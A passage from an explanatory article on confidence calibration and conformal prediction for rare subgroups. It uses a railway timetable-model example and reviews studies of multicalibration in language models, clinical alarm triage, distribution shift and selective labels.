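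The upper limit requires misfits that vary continuously. With 10,000 cases and two groups, coverage on the holidays lies between 95% and 97%. With 50 groups, the upper limit is above 100%, so the holiday sets could be much wider than necessary. A group's rarity can make its sets too wide, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee of at least 95% coverage. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, the regression without the new case gave noticeably too little coverage when the number of groups was 5% to 10% of the number of cases.

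Correct coverage in every group can still be worthless, because a method could output every minute of the day for 95% of holiday questions and an empty set for the rest. Jung and colleagues therefore offer a second algorithm, which also requires the right coverage at each threshold value within each group. They call this requirement quantile multicalibration. The algorithm works by patching, much like the one for confidence scores, and has the same weakness for small groups. With a tolerance of 0.01, it guarantees nothing for the holidays.

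On census data from California, both algorithms came very close to a 90% target in every group tested. But Jung and colleagues left out the four race categories with the least data, so the groups covered only five of the nine.

### Nineteen cases for a 95% guarantee

With a separate quantile, step 3 asks for the *k*th smallest misfit among the group's own *n* past cases. If *k* is greater than *n*, there is no such misfit, and the standard rule is to output every possible answer. A finite threshold therefore requires

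$$(n+1)(1-\alpha)\le n,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ge\frac{1}{\alpha}-1.$$

Coverage of 95% therefore requires at least 19 cases, and coverage of 99% requires at least 99. With fewer cases, the widest set that the data can support uses the largest misfit seen so far as its cutoff, and its coverage is *n*/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of cases.

These figures are averages over all the samples the railway might have drawn. Any one sample could, by chance, contain only mild errors, and its threshold would then be too low for every later passenger. If there are no ties, the chance that using the largest of *n* misfits as the threshold gives true coverage below 95% is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>.

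| Past cases in the group | Average coverage of the widest finite set | Chance that its true coverage is below 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.3% | 77% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 60% |
| 19 | 95.0% | 38% |
| 59 | 98.3% | 5% |

Nineteen holidays are enough for the formal guarantee, but the railway needs 59 to be 95% confident that the set it actually uses covers at least 95% of holiday questions. Both numbers are far below the 738 needed to measure accuracy to within 5 percentage points, because a set can make up for scarce data by being wide.

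### Patients with the highest risk

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, studied how scarce data affects forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. Two models predicted patients' biomarkers and cognitive scores up to four years after a first visit, in cohorts of 400 and 658 people. Before looking at coverage, the researchers chose the highest-risk group for each attribute, such as people with two copies of the APOE4 gene variant. In 57 of 68 combinations of group, cohort, model and target, a standard method's prediction sets contained the true value too rarely for the high-risk group. The abstract attributes all 57 failures to thresholds set on the whole population, but they probably include failures of separate group thresholds too, since the paper's breakdown gives failure rates of 44% for population thresholds and 71% for group thresholds.

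The table shows the coverage for one model in the smaller cohort, with a target of 95%.

| Group | Test visits | Population threshold | Group's own threshold | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of APOE4 | 45 | 95.6% | 57.8% | 93.3% |
| Dementia rating above 4 | 40 | 87.5% | 72.5% | 95.0% |
| Low score on a cognitive test | 45 | 95.6% | 66.7% | 95.6% |
| Men | 277 | 97.8% | 93.5% | 96.0% |

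Separate thresholds did worst for the rare groups they were meant to protect. Zhong and colleagues considered an infinite range useless to a doctor, so when a group had too few cases, they set its threshold to its largest past misfit. Across 1,346 small sets of calibration cases, coverage followed *k*/(*n* + 1) almost exactly. This is consistent with the theorem, because the standard rule would have returned infinite ranges for these patients, whereas the finite ranges hid the lack of data.

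Rarity was one of two causes. The other was that some high-risk groups had more very large errors than other patients, so a population threshold was too low for them however much data went into it. These groups need their own thresholds, but each has few cases from which to set one. To get more, the researchers divided the patients into ten parts and pooled the errors from nine of them, computing each error with a model that had not trained on that patient. This raised the typical number of calibration visits per group and forecast date from about 17 to 78. They also never let a group's threshold fall below the population's.

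The correction brought most groups close to the target but widened the ranges. For patients with a dementia rating above 4, they were 1.6 times as wide as the pooled population range. The evidence for any one group is limited. With 40 visits, 95% coverage means 38 were covered, and one more miss would have lowered it to 92.5%. Pooling also has a weaker proven guarantee, roughly 90% coverage overall for a target of 95%. Coverage for APOE4 carriers with a high dementia rating, who had about 12 calibration cases, was still only 91%, close to the 12/13 (about 92%) that the formula predicts.

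Separate thresholds are not clearly better even when each group has more than the minimum number of cases. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, predicted Americans' views on AI for 12 groups defined by race and education, with 32 to 355 calibration cases each and a target of 90%. Separate thresholds increased the average gap between the best- and worst-covered groups from 13.5 to 14.7 percentage points. Moving each threshold partway back towards the common one reduced the gap to 13.3 points. Much of this gap must be sampling noise, because the groups' coverages averaged over 100 random splits differed by only 5.6 points under the common threshold. But a real operator calibrates once, so the noise in that one calibration affects its users.

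### Silenced alarms in intensive care

An average guarantee can also hide a high error rate in one group when a system chooses between actions. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) used 5,037 alarms for a dangerous heart rhythm, 71% of them false. Their system keeps an alarm, silences it or defers it for review. It guarantees, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of silenced alarms are genuine. The method tests possible cut-offs on labelled alarms and corrects for the number tested. It does not produce prediction sets, but its guarantee is also an average over all cases.

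About 6% of the evaluated alarms had no usable pulse or blood-pressure signal. Among these, 16 of the 213 silenced alarms (7.5%) were genuine, compared with 180 of the 6,133 silenced alarms (2.9%) when every signal was present. The rate was about 2.6 times as high in the smaller group, although the overall rate stayed within the limit. Syed and Yasaei stress that this doesn't violate the guarantee, which does not cover subgroups.

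The counts are totals from three training runs that share the same alarms, so they provide less evidence than their size suggests, though the group exceeded 5% in two of the three runs. The counts also describe the alarms that the system silenced, so they don't show that a genuine alarm without a pulse signal is more likely to be silenced than other genuine alarms.

The group is easy to recognise, so the hospital could choose never to silence the group's alarms. In these counts, that would bring back 197 (3%) of the about 6,150 false alarms that the system had silenced. Certifying the group separately would be harder, because it has few silenced alarms and each additional test makes the correction stricter.

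### A wide set or a low score

Suppose the railway has only ten labelled holidays, and the model was right on two of them. The corrected confidence score is 0.20, which looks just as precise as a 0.20 based on 1,000 holidays. But a valid 95% set for the departure time has to include every time of day, which amounts to abstaining and makes it obvious how little data there is.

With 1,000 holidays the set becomes finite, and it can be more useful than the score. A passenger who sees "10:15, plus or minus 45 minutes" knows to be at the station by 9:30, while one who sees a score of 0.20 learns only that 10:15 is probably wrong. However, a set can be wide because the railway has few labelled cases or because holiday trains are themselves unpredictable, and it's impossible to tell which from the width alone.

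Sets are much less informative for yes-or-no outcomes. If a tool predicts whether the model's answer is right, the 95% set on holidays has to include both "right" and "wrong", since "wrong" alone would cover only 80% of cases. The score of 0.20 is far more informative, and a person can weigh it against the effort of checking the timetable.

Neither method helps unless something marks which questions are about holidays. Once they are marked, the railway can combine the two methods by giving no finite range until it has enough labelled holidays and by showing how many cases each reported score is based on.

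## Tests on language models

In four studies of open language models, correcting confidence group by group improved it within groups that make up a few percent of cases or more. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so none of the studies tested a frontier model. The studies also don't establish whether correction works for groups of 1% or less, because they left such groups out or had too few labelled cases to measure them.

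### Groups built from the prompt

In 2024, Detommaso and colleagues applied multicalibration to language models. They tested four open models on six question sets and held out a fifth of each set for the final measurements. To get an initial score, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and divided the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

The researchers grouped prompts in two ways. In the first, they used a separate text encoder to turn each question into a list of numbers, then sorted similar questions into clusters. In the second, called self-annotation, a language model answered questions about the prompt, such as whether it was ambiguous or concerned mathematics. In the experiments, a language model drew up 23 categories, from "Geometry" to "Common Misconceptions", and then chose the ones that fitted each question.

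Most of the improvement came from correcting the scores, and using groups added very little. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, an improved multicalibration method with cluster groups lowered the average Brier score from 0.305 to 0.225. A simple rescaling that ignored the groups lowered it to 0.228. The original patching algorithm lowered it only to 0.252 because it tended to fit noise.

The researchers also measured calibration within 16 MMLU topics, using self-annotated groups for the correction. They reported squared errors, whose square roots give the typical gap between confidence and accuracy in percentage points. Over all topics, this gap fell from 30.1 points to 15.2 with groups and to 16.5 with rescaling alone. The groups made a bigger difference on some topics, such as security, where the gap fell from 39 points to 15 with groups and to 19 with rescaling alone. But the multicalibration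 method did best on only ten of the 16 topics.

### Little-known people in generated biographies

Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, found a much larger benefit from groups. They had Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct write biographies of 8,541 people, whose names came from real Google queries and related Wikipedia articles, and split the biographies into about 504,000 claims. One confidence score for each claim was the share of four further biographies of the same person that supported it.

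Liu and Wu used Wikidata, a public database, to record each person's nationality and sex or gender, whether the person played professional sport or had an entry in a film database, and how many properties Wikidata listed for the person. These attributes, alone and in pairs, gave 77 groups. The baseline was Platt scaling, which uses only the score, and the group version added a constant for each group to the same regression.

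For Llama, Platt scaling left a typical gap of 1.5 percentage points across all claims, but 24 points in the worst group. Adding the groups reduced the worst gap to 8 points. The results for Mistral were almost the same.

The worst group under Platt scaling was people from Europe or the Middle East with few Wikidata properties. The five groups that gained most from the correction all consisted of people with few properties. Liu and Wu suggest that such people appear less often in the models' training data. These exceptions don't show up in an average, but a simple test can find them, since anyone can look up a person's Wikidata entry before reading the biography.

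The gains shrank with less data. On a set of 683 people, the groups reduced Llama's worst gap only from 22 to 19 points.

Liu and Wu also used conformal prediction to remove doubtful claims, so that all the remaining claims in a biography would be right with a chosen probability. One standard method missed a 90% target by 5.6 percentage points on average for Llama's biographies of people with few Wikidata properties. Including the groups reduced the average miss to 1.7 points. On the smaller set, the groups made no difference. Only 546 biographies were available to set the thresholds, so a group with 5% of them had about 27.

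### Groups built from the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning can reveal that an answer is doubtful. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) used this reasoning to form groups. They tested Qwen3-8B on two multiple-choice sets, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, and two short-answer sets, TriviaQA and PopQA. The initial score again came from asking the model whether its answer was correct.

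A second model, Gemma4-31B, read each chain of reasoning and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, treated two answers as plausible, or corrected an earlier claim. Gemma didn't see the original question or the correct answer. The researchers also built topic groups by clustering the original questions, much as Detommaso and colleagues had done.

On PopQA, a correction based only on the score left a typical gap of 66 percentage points in the worst topic. Adding the topic groups reduced the gap to 30 points, while adding the reasoning groups instead reduced it to 44.

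A topic can look well calibrated because errors within it cancel out. After the topic correction, 87 MMLU answers about computer security had scores between 0.7 and 0.8, with an average score of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. The model had considered more than one plausible answer in 34 of these cases, and it was right in only half of them. It was right in 90.6% of the other 53, although the two groups had almost identical average scores.

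The 34 answers make up 0.8% of the MMLU answers in the evaluation, and their average score exceeded their accuracy by about 26 points. Sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain this gap, because the 95% interval for their accuracy runs from about 32% to 68%. But the researchers picked this case as an illustration from many combinations of topic, score and reasoning, so it is weaker evidence than a group chosen in advance would be.

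Simple features of the text worked nearly as well as the second model's judgements. The Brier score on MMLU was 0.127 with topics alone and 0.112 with topics and the ten questions. It was 0.118 when the questions were replaced with the length of the reasoning and the frequency of phrases such as "perhaps", "however" and "I think".

This method only needs features of the written reasoning to correlate with errors, and to keep doing so. The reasoning doesn't have to be a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. Fedorova and colleagues never use the corrected scores to train the model, so the method puts no training pressure on how the model writes.

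The corrections also depend heavily on the questions used to fit them. Qwen3-8B is right on 83% of MMLU questions but only 21% of PopQA questions, so a correction fitted on PopQA lowers confidence scores. Applying the PopQA topic correction to MMLU worsened the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.432, while a correction using reasoning groups alone gave 0.240. Adding reasoning groups to topics helped in all 12 transfers between question sets, but some transferred corrections were still worse than no correction.

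### Groups found from the errors

In the other studies, researchers chose the groups, or the method for forming them, without using the model's errors on the evaluation questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used the method described earlier, which searches for regions where a model's scores are too high or too low. They fitted it on 80% of the cases and measured calibration on a separate 10%, so the search did not use the test outcomes.

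The researchers tested 12 models from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families on MMLU, MMLU-Pro, a set of medical exam questions, and a set of human preferences between two responses. These were base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. They chose base models because earlier work suggests that such training can worsen calibration, and because base models' scores vary more. The results may therefore differ for the versions that people use.

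In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, the worst region's calibration error was at least 0.06 above the overall error. For example, Qwen3-8B was overconfident about some human preferences and underconfident about others. The dataset's own division into questions about helpfulness and harmlessness did not reveal this pattern.

Within several model families, the errors varied more from region to region as the models got larger. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that larger models may improve unevenly across subjects, leaving their confidence too high or too low in some subjects. If so, better average calibration in a larger model would be poor evidence about its calibration on exceptions.

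The researchers also used the estimated errors to correct the scores. This local correction reduced the error in the overconfident and underconfident regions without worsening calibration where it had been good. Isotonic regression and temperature scaling, which use only the score, improved calibration over all cases but often made it worse in the regions that had been well calibrated.

The regions are only partly reproducible. For three models tested on the preference data, runs from different random starts gave error estimates that correlated at 0.84 to 0.95 and agreed on whether the score was too high or too low in 79% to 86% of cases. A region from one run is therefore a good place to look for a problem, but its boundary is too uncertain to define a fixed group.

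### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A reviewer who can check only some of the answers needs the wrong ones to have lower scores. Corrections that use only the score usually don't help, because they keep the answers in the same order. A group correction can change the order by lowering one group's scores relative to another's.

The results of Detommaso and colleagues show how easily better calibration can be mistaken for better ranking. They counted an answer as predicted right if its score was at least one half. On MMLU, these predictions were correct 49.6% of the time with the original scores, 63.0% after rescaling and 63.4% with multicalibration. Nearly all of the gain came from moving scores across the cutoff.

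On MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, multicalibration and rescaling both gave 77.8% correct predictions and a Brier score of 0.173. If 22.2% of the models' answers were right, giving every answer a score of 0.222 would give the same results. The corrected scores therefore probably contained almost no information about which answers were right.

Fedorova and colleagues' results are more encouraging. The table compares their Brier scores with *p*(1 − *p*), the Brier score from assigning every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy *p*.

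| Question set | Accuracy | Constant score | Correction from score only | Topics | Topics and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.3% | 0.139 | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.112 |
| MMLU-Pro | 75.4% | 0.186 | 0.184 | 0.163 | 0.139 |
| TriviaQA | 62.0% | 0.236 | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.163 |
| PopQA | 21.1% | 0.166 | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.109 |

On the two multiple-choice sets, the score-only correction was barely better than giving every answer the same score, so the original score was almost no help in identifying wrong answers. The score-only correction removed most of the overall calibration error, so further reductions in the Brier score must have come mainly from separating answers with different chances of being right. On MMLU, the Brier score with topics and reasoning was 19% below that of the constant score. Most of this improvement came from the reasoning groups, whereas on PopQA most of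 the improvement came from the topics.

The groups improved the ranking because they added information that the score lacked. The gain would probably be smaller with a better initial score, such as one from a tool that already took the reasoning as input.

### When a model supplies the labels

Most of the labels in these studies came from answer keys or people. Liu and Wu had too many claims to label this way, so they used Llama 2 7B Chat to check each claim against passages from Wikipedia and combined its results with those of another language model. Llama had also written some of the biographies. Liu and Wu cite earlier work in which automatic checks of this kind agreed well with human annotators.

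Good agreement on average doesn't guarantee good labels within a group. Little-known people tend to have shorter Wikipedia articles, so a true claim about them is more likely to be missing from the passages, and the checker may then mark it as false. Some of the large gap for people with few Wikidata properties could therefore come from labeling errors. Checking a few hundred claims from that group by hand would show whether it does.

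Correction copies such errors into the scores. Suppose the railway has a language model grade the timetable model's holiday answers, and this grader accepts every right answer and 30% of the wrong ones. The accuracy on holidays would then appear to be

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44.

The corrected holiday score would be 0.44, 24 percentage points too high, and an audit with the same grader would not detect the error. If the grader, like the model, relied on the weekday timetable, it would accept nearly every holiday answer, and the correction would raise the score instead of lowering it. A grader that shares the model's shortcut is therefore least accurate on the cases where the labels matter most.

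Mistakes in assigning cases to groups do less harm. If a model sometimes misses signs of uncertainty in another model's reasoning, the group of uncertain cases becomes less distinct, but the outcomes recorded for its members are still correct. Fedorova and colleagues tested this by replacing Gemma4-31B with two smaller models. With topics included, the Brier score on MMLU rose from 0.112 to 0.121 and 0.124 with the two replacements, still below the 0.127 for topics alone.

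### How small the groups were

| Study | Groups | Labels | Smallest groups evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detommaso and colleagues | Clusters of questions; categories chosen by a model | Answer keys; word overlap with the key for TriviaQA | Not stated |
| Liu and Wu | Attributes from Wikidata | Language models checking Wikipedia | 5% of the test set |
| Kobalczyk and van der Schaar | Regions found from the errors | Answer keys; human preferences | No fixed minimum; the worst regions averaged 41% where gaps were large |
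| Fedorova and colleagues | Clusters of questions; features of the reasoning | Answer keys | 1% of the calibration sample for topics |

Liu and Wu left out groups below 5% so that very rare groups would not distort the results. Their test sets contained about 1,700 people, so a 1% group would have had about 17. Detommaso and colleagues' improved algorithm also stops when the next set to correct is too small. This protects against noise but can leave a rare group's scores unchanged.

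Fedorova and colleagues tested the groups closest in size to the holiday group. They required each topic to make up at least 1% of the calibration sample, which excluded three of the 37 PopQA topics and none from the other datasets. The rarest reasoning group, in which the model left a contradiction unresolved, made up 2.8% of all evaluated answers.

But 1% of the 4,126 MMLU answers in the evaluation is only 41, and the researchers spread each topic's answers over ten score bins. Even if every score were accurate, chance would produce a squared calibration error of about

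$$\frac{\text{number of bins}\times\text{average of }p(1-p)}{\text{number of answers}}=\frac{10\times 0.127}{41}\approx 0.031,$$

provided that all ten bins contained answers. After the topic correction, the measured error for the worst MMLU topic was also 0.031, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 18 percentage points. If that topic was close to the 1% minimum, its scores could have been accurate or wrong by several points, and the measurement could not tell which. On PopQA, the worst topic's error was 0.090, about three times what chance would produce in a topic of that size, so some real miscalibration probably remained.

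Standard question sets are too small to do much better. Measuring accuracy to within 5 percentage points takes 738 labelled members of a group, and a group that makes up 1% of MMLU has only about 140 questions. To test correction on a rare exception, researchers would have to choose the exception first, then write or collect several hundred questions about it.

### Groups built from repeated answers

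An operator could also form groups by adapting the score that Liu and Wu based on repeated biographies. The operator would ask the model each question several times, in slightly different words, group the questions on which its answers disagree, and measure the accuracy within that group. Forming the group requires no labels. However, the model has to answer each question several times, and the test can only reveal errors that vary between tries. It would miss the holidays if the timetable model gave the same wrong departure time on every try.

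## When exceptions become more common after release

All the guarantees so far assume that future cases resemble the labelled ones. If a rare exception becomes common after release, a model that gives every case the same score can become badly miscalibrated overall. Scores corrected within each group stay calibrated as long as the model's accuracy within each group doesn't change. Detecting such a change requires new outcomes.

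### From 1% of cases to 20%

Suppose the railway releases the timetable model just before a season with many public holidays, and holiday questions rise from 1% to 20% of the total. The model is as accurate as before on each kind of question, but its overall accuracy falls to

0.80 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.816.

| | 1% holidays | 20% holidays |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.2% | 81.6% |
| Average score, same for every question | 96.2% | 96.2% |
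| Average score, corrected by group | 96.2% | 81.6% |

The uniform score was perfectly calibrated before the change and is now 14.6 percentage points too high. The corrected scores are still 0.97 and 0.20, but more questions now get 0.20. Their average therefore falls along with the accuracy, without the railway needing new labels.

### One set of scores for many populations

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, proved a general version of this result. Let *w*(*x*) be the share of input *x* in the new population divided by its share in the old one. In the example, *w* is 20 for holiday questions and about 0.81 for the rest. Weighting the old cases by *w* reproduces the new mix, so

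$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\,Y-f(X)\,]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\,w(X)\,(Y-f(X))\,].$$

The right-hand side is the multiaccuracy error with *w* in place of a group marker. If the group class contains *w* and every function in the class has error at most α, the average score in the new population is within α of the accuracy there. If the class contains only an approximation to *w*, the bound grows by the average distance between *w* and that approximation.

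The usual alternative, propensity weighting, estimates *w* separately for each new population from a sample of its inputs. Kim and colleagues fit their scores without such a sample, so one set of scores can serve every population whose *w* is in the class. *HappyMap* (2023) extends the result from averages to prediction and uncertainty estimates. Ye and Li prove that multicalibration can also carry over to the new population. This requires the class to contain *w* multiplied by each group's marker, because the errors must stay small within every group of that population.

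Kim and colleagues tested the idea by using one US health survey, with 20,050 adults, to estimate 15-year mortality in another. In the first survey 27.7% had died, compared with 17.6% in the second, so reusing the first figure would give an error of 10.1 percentage points. Propensity weighting reduced the error to 2.4 points. A random forest reduced it to 1.1, and adding a multiaccuracy correction to the forest reduced it to 0.5.

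The smallest group, people recorded as neither white, Black nor Hispanic, grew from 1.6% of the first survey to 4.0% of the second. Their mortality in the second survey was 9.0%. The forest's estimate was 3.5 percentage points too high. The corrected estimate was 2.1 points too low, a smaller error but still almost a quarter of the actual rate. For people aged 75 and over, the correction increased the error from 0.5 to 2.2 points.

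### What a large weight does to the bound

The theorem requires a small error for *w* itself. A developer who has only checked yes-or-no groups must multiply each group's mass-weighted error by its weight. With a tolerance of ε for both holidays and ordinary days, the bound on the new average is

20ε + 0.81ε ≈ 20.8ε,

or 20.8 percentage points at ε = 0.01. The real error can come close to this. The uncorrected timetable model meets a tolerance of 0.01 on the old mix, and its average score is 14.6 points too high on the new one.

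By contrast, a tolerance on the error within each group still holds when exceptions become more common. If the average score is within 5 points of the accuracy both on holidays and on ordinary days, it is within 5 points for any mix of the two. An operator who expects the mix to change therefore has another reason to set the tolerance within each group.

Sampling noise also matters more after the shift. The railway's 10,000 labelled cases include about 100 holiday cases, so the standard error of its holiday accuracy is 4 points. When holidays make up 1% of questions, this error adds almost nothing to the uncertainty of the overall average. At 20%, it raises the standard error of that average from about 0.2 to 0.8 points.

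The class of functions used to search for errors also has to suit the shift. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues used 31,319 online interviews to estimate turnout in the 2014 US midterm election, and simulated increasingly extreme changes in who was interviewed. A correction that searched for errors with decision trees worked well when a decision tree had generated the shift, but left considerable errors when the shift followed a logistic model. A correction based on linear regression had low errors overall.

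### Measuring how common something is

Researchers often use a classifier to estimate how common something is, such as the share of posts that break a rule. The standard method measures the classifier's error rates on labelled cases and uses them to correct the raw count. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, point out that each method of this kind is unbiased only if some property stays stable between the labelled data and the new data.

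Error rates often change. Suppose the railway has a tool that flags 90% of the timetable model's wrong answers on ordinary days but only 10% on holidays, and never flags a right answer. In the old mix of questions, the tool catches 73% of all wrong answers, so the railway divides the share of answers flagged by 0.73 to estimate the share that are wrong. When holidays rise to 20% of questions, the tool flags 3.8% of answers, and the railway estimates that 5.1% are wrong. The true figure is 18.4%, which is exactly what averaging the group-corrected scores gives.

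In *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*, Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026) prove that multicalibration is sufficient for unbiased estimates when only the mix of inputs changes. In their simulation, the bias of standard methods grew with the size of the shift, while the multicalibrated estimator's bias stayed near zero. Multicalibration also substantially reduced bias in two real applications, estimating employment in different US states from census survey data and classifying political texts from four countries with a language model.

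Linder and colleagues add that the calibration data should cover the main features on which the new populations may differ. For the railway, those features include the date. The study concerns totals for whole populations, where errors on individual texts can cancel, so it is weaker evidence about the score on any one answer.

Reweighting can also help prediction sets. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) describes a test on medical questions. The researchers set thresholds on easy questions and applied them to harder ones, where the language model made more false claims. Coverage was too low in some groups and too high in others. The researchers then trained a small classifier to estimate *w* from the lengths of prompts and responses and a measure of how factual the responses seemed. These weights moved coverage closer to the target without removing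 many more claims. The method needs a sample of the new questions, but not their outcomes.

### When the old labels stop applying

All these results assume that the chance of a right answer to a given input stays the same. Suppose the railway changes its holiday service and the model's holiday accuracy drops from 20% to 5%. The corrected score would still be 0.20, and counting the incoming holiday questions would not reveal the drop. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a related limit for prediction sets. If the inputs and their relation to the outcome can both change, old labels and new unlabelled inputs are not enough to guarantee useful sets that cover every possible answer at the required rate.

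The theorem also fails for inputs that never appeared in the old data, such as questions about the first strike. Their share of the old data is zero, so *w* is undefined, and no weighting of the old cases can represent them.

Whether a shift changes only the mix depends on what information the input includes. If passengers give just a station and a weekday, and holidays are spread evenly over both, a rise in holiday travel doesn't change the distribution of inputs. Then *w* is 1 everywhere, but accuracy at every input falls from 96.2% to 81.6%. The uniform score was exactly multicalibrated on this input before the shift, but that doesn't keep it calibrated afterwards.

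Knowing the groups doesn't help if the outcome rates within them change. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports experiments in which such changes increased the difference in average bias between groups for every training method tested, because the scores still reflected the old rates. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extends multicalibration to some of these shifts by using group functions that depend on the outcome as well as the input, but the developer still has to choose functions that match the shift.

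A few new labels can make up for some of this. *BUDDY*, a method for language models, fits corrections by group on a large old dataset, then adjusts them with a small labelled sample from the new population. It gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. The method assumes the two populations overlap, so it would not help with the first strike either.

### Learning from each outcome as it arrives

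Online multicalibration doesn't assume a fixed population. In each round, the algorithm receives a question and assigns a probability to each score it might give. The outcome is then settled, the algorithm draws its score from those probabilities, and it uses the outcome to adjust later scores. The guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses every question and outcome. The draw must be random, because an opponent who could predict the score could make the answer wrong whenever the score was at least 50% and right otherwise, leaving every score off by at least 50 percentage points.

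The error is the standard multicalibration error, summed over *T* rounds instead of averaged. The best algorithms keep it to about *T*<sup>2/3</sup> for every group in a long list. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* proves that no algorithm can do better in general, except by logarithmic factors.

The same trade-off between rounding and noise produces both this exponent and the cube in the rate for randomly drawn cases. The exponent applies even to a forecaster who knows the true probability in every round and reports it rounded to the best number of levels.

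A forecaster might try to beat this by reporting scores that differ from the true probabilities, so that the errors cancel. The proof rules this out with three groups: cases with scores well above the true probability, well below it, and close to it. Inaccurate scores build up errors in the first two groups, and accurate scores still leave errors from random noise in the third. These groups depend on the score. If groups can depend only on the input, the proof needs about (log *T*)³ of them.

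A guarantee in terms of *T* is very weak for a rare group. If 300 of 30,000 questions are about holidays, *T*<sup>2/3</sup> is about 970, or 3.2 per holiday question, which is more than the largest possible error of 1. Lowering the bound to 0.05 per holiday question would take 8 billion questions in total, the same number that the general rate for randomly drawn labelled cases gave earlier.

But the lower bound doesn't mean that holiday scores have to be this bad. For a short, fixed list of groups that depend only on the input, the same paper shows how to run a separate calibration algorithm for each combination of groups. The error for each combination then depends on how often it occurs. If the total error over *n* questions grows as *n*<sup>2/3</sup>, then, ignoring constants, 300 holiday questions have a total error of about 45, or an average of 15 percentage points per question, and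 8,000 have an average of 5 points. The best possible rate for plain calibration is unknown, but it is no better than about *n*<sup>0.54</sup>, which gives an average of about 7 points for 300 questions.

These figures allow for an opponent. If the model's holiday accuracy stays at 20%, the average of 300 outcomes has a standard error of only 2.3 points, so the railway can use that average instead.

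The online guarantee also covers the whole sequence of cases, so it can hide a recent change in accuracy. If the model is right on the first 150 holiday questions and wrong on the next 150, a constant confidence score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated over all 300. Adding groups such as "holiday questions this month" would expose the change, but each would have even fewer cases.

### Users who look for the exceptions

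Users may raise the share of exceptions on purpose. Suppose the railway compensates passengers who miss a train because the model gave a wrong time with a score above 0.9. The uniform score of 0.96 gives anyone who wants compensation a reason to ask about holidays, where 80% of answers are wrong. If everyone asked only about holidays, accuracy would fall to 20% but the score wouldn't change. Correcting the holiday score to 0.20 removes the incentive, whatever share of questions are about holidays.

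Passengers could then look for holiday questions that the railway's test fails to recognise. In the earlier example, a proxy based on wording missed 20 of 100 holiday questions, which got a score of about 0.968. Passengers who copied the wording of those questions would also get a high score on answers that are usually wrong. The weights *w* for these passengers depend on a combination of date and wording that isn't in the class.

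Online multicalibration accounts for users who choose their questions this way, but only for the groups on its list. The railway would have to add the new wording as a group and observe enough outcomes to correct that group's score.

### Outcomes that nobody records

After release, the operator often learns the outcome for only some cases. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces this problem, called selective labels, to machine learning work from 2017 and to older medical research on "verification bias". A diagnostic test can look better or worse than it is if doctors confirm the diagnosis only in patients they select for further tests.

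Suppose railway staff check only answers that score below 0.9. They would never check an answer from the uncorrected timetable model, so they would never discover its errors on holidays. Once the correction lowers the score for holiday answers to 0.20, staff check all of those answers, but none of the ordinary ones at 0.97, where the next exception will appear.

Relying on complaints is worse, because whether a passenger complains depends on whether the answer was right. If the railway hears about half of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, the recorded accuracy is 76% on ordinary days and 2% on holidays, while the true accuracy is 97% and 20%. Scores fitted to these records would be far too low, and more records of the same kind would not correct them.

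*An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) gives the first online multicalibration algorithms for cases where outcomes are observed for only some predictions, as when a lender sees repayments only on the loans it makes. The algorithms use importance sampling, which gives an observed outcome more weight the less likely it was to be observed. The railway could do something similar by checking a random 2% of high-scoring answers and counting each one 50 times.

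Random checks reveal a large shift quickly. Among 10,000 questions with the uniform score, staff would check 200 answers and expect about 8 errors. If questions about holidays had risen to 20% of the total, they would find about 37 errors. A new exception that makes up 1% of questions is much harder to notice, because only about two of the 200 checked answers would concern it. Staff can count questions about exceptions the railway already knows about without checking any answers, and then check a larger share of those answers to see whether accuracy within the group has changed.

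## Deciding what to review and what to release

Checking answers takes time, so an operator must choose which ones a person should review. The operator can do this with simple arithmetic if the confidence score is calibrated for the kind of question being asked. Deciding whether to release a model also requires accuracy figures for each kind of case, because a model can have a good average by doing well only on common cases. No current law or company policy described below requires multicalibration, though ordinary tests on a short list of groups would give much of the same protection.

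### The cost of acting alone

Let one human review cost 1, and let an error that reaches the user cost *R*. If an answer is right with probability *p*, acting on it without a review costs *R*(1 − *p*) on average. That is cheaper than a review when

$$p>1-\frac{1}{R}.$$

If an error costs as much as four reviews, the model should therefore act alone only when its confidence is above 75%. (This assumes that the reviewer always gets the answer right.)

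The timetable model's uniform score of 0.9623 is above this threshold, so every holiday answer goes out unchecked. Since 80% of those answers are wrong, the expected loss from releasing one is 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 times the loss from reviewing it. With the corrected score of 0.20, they all go to staff for review.

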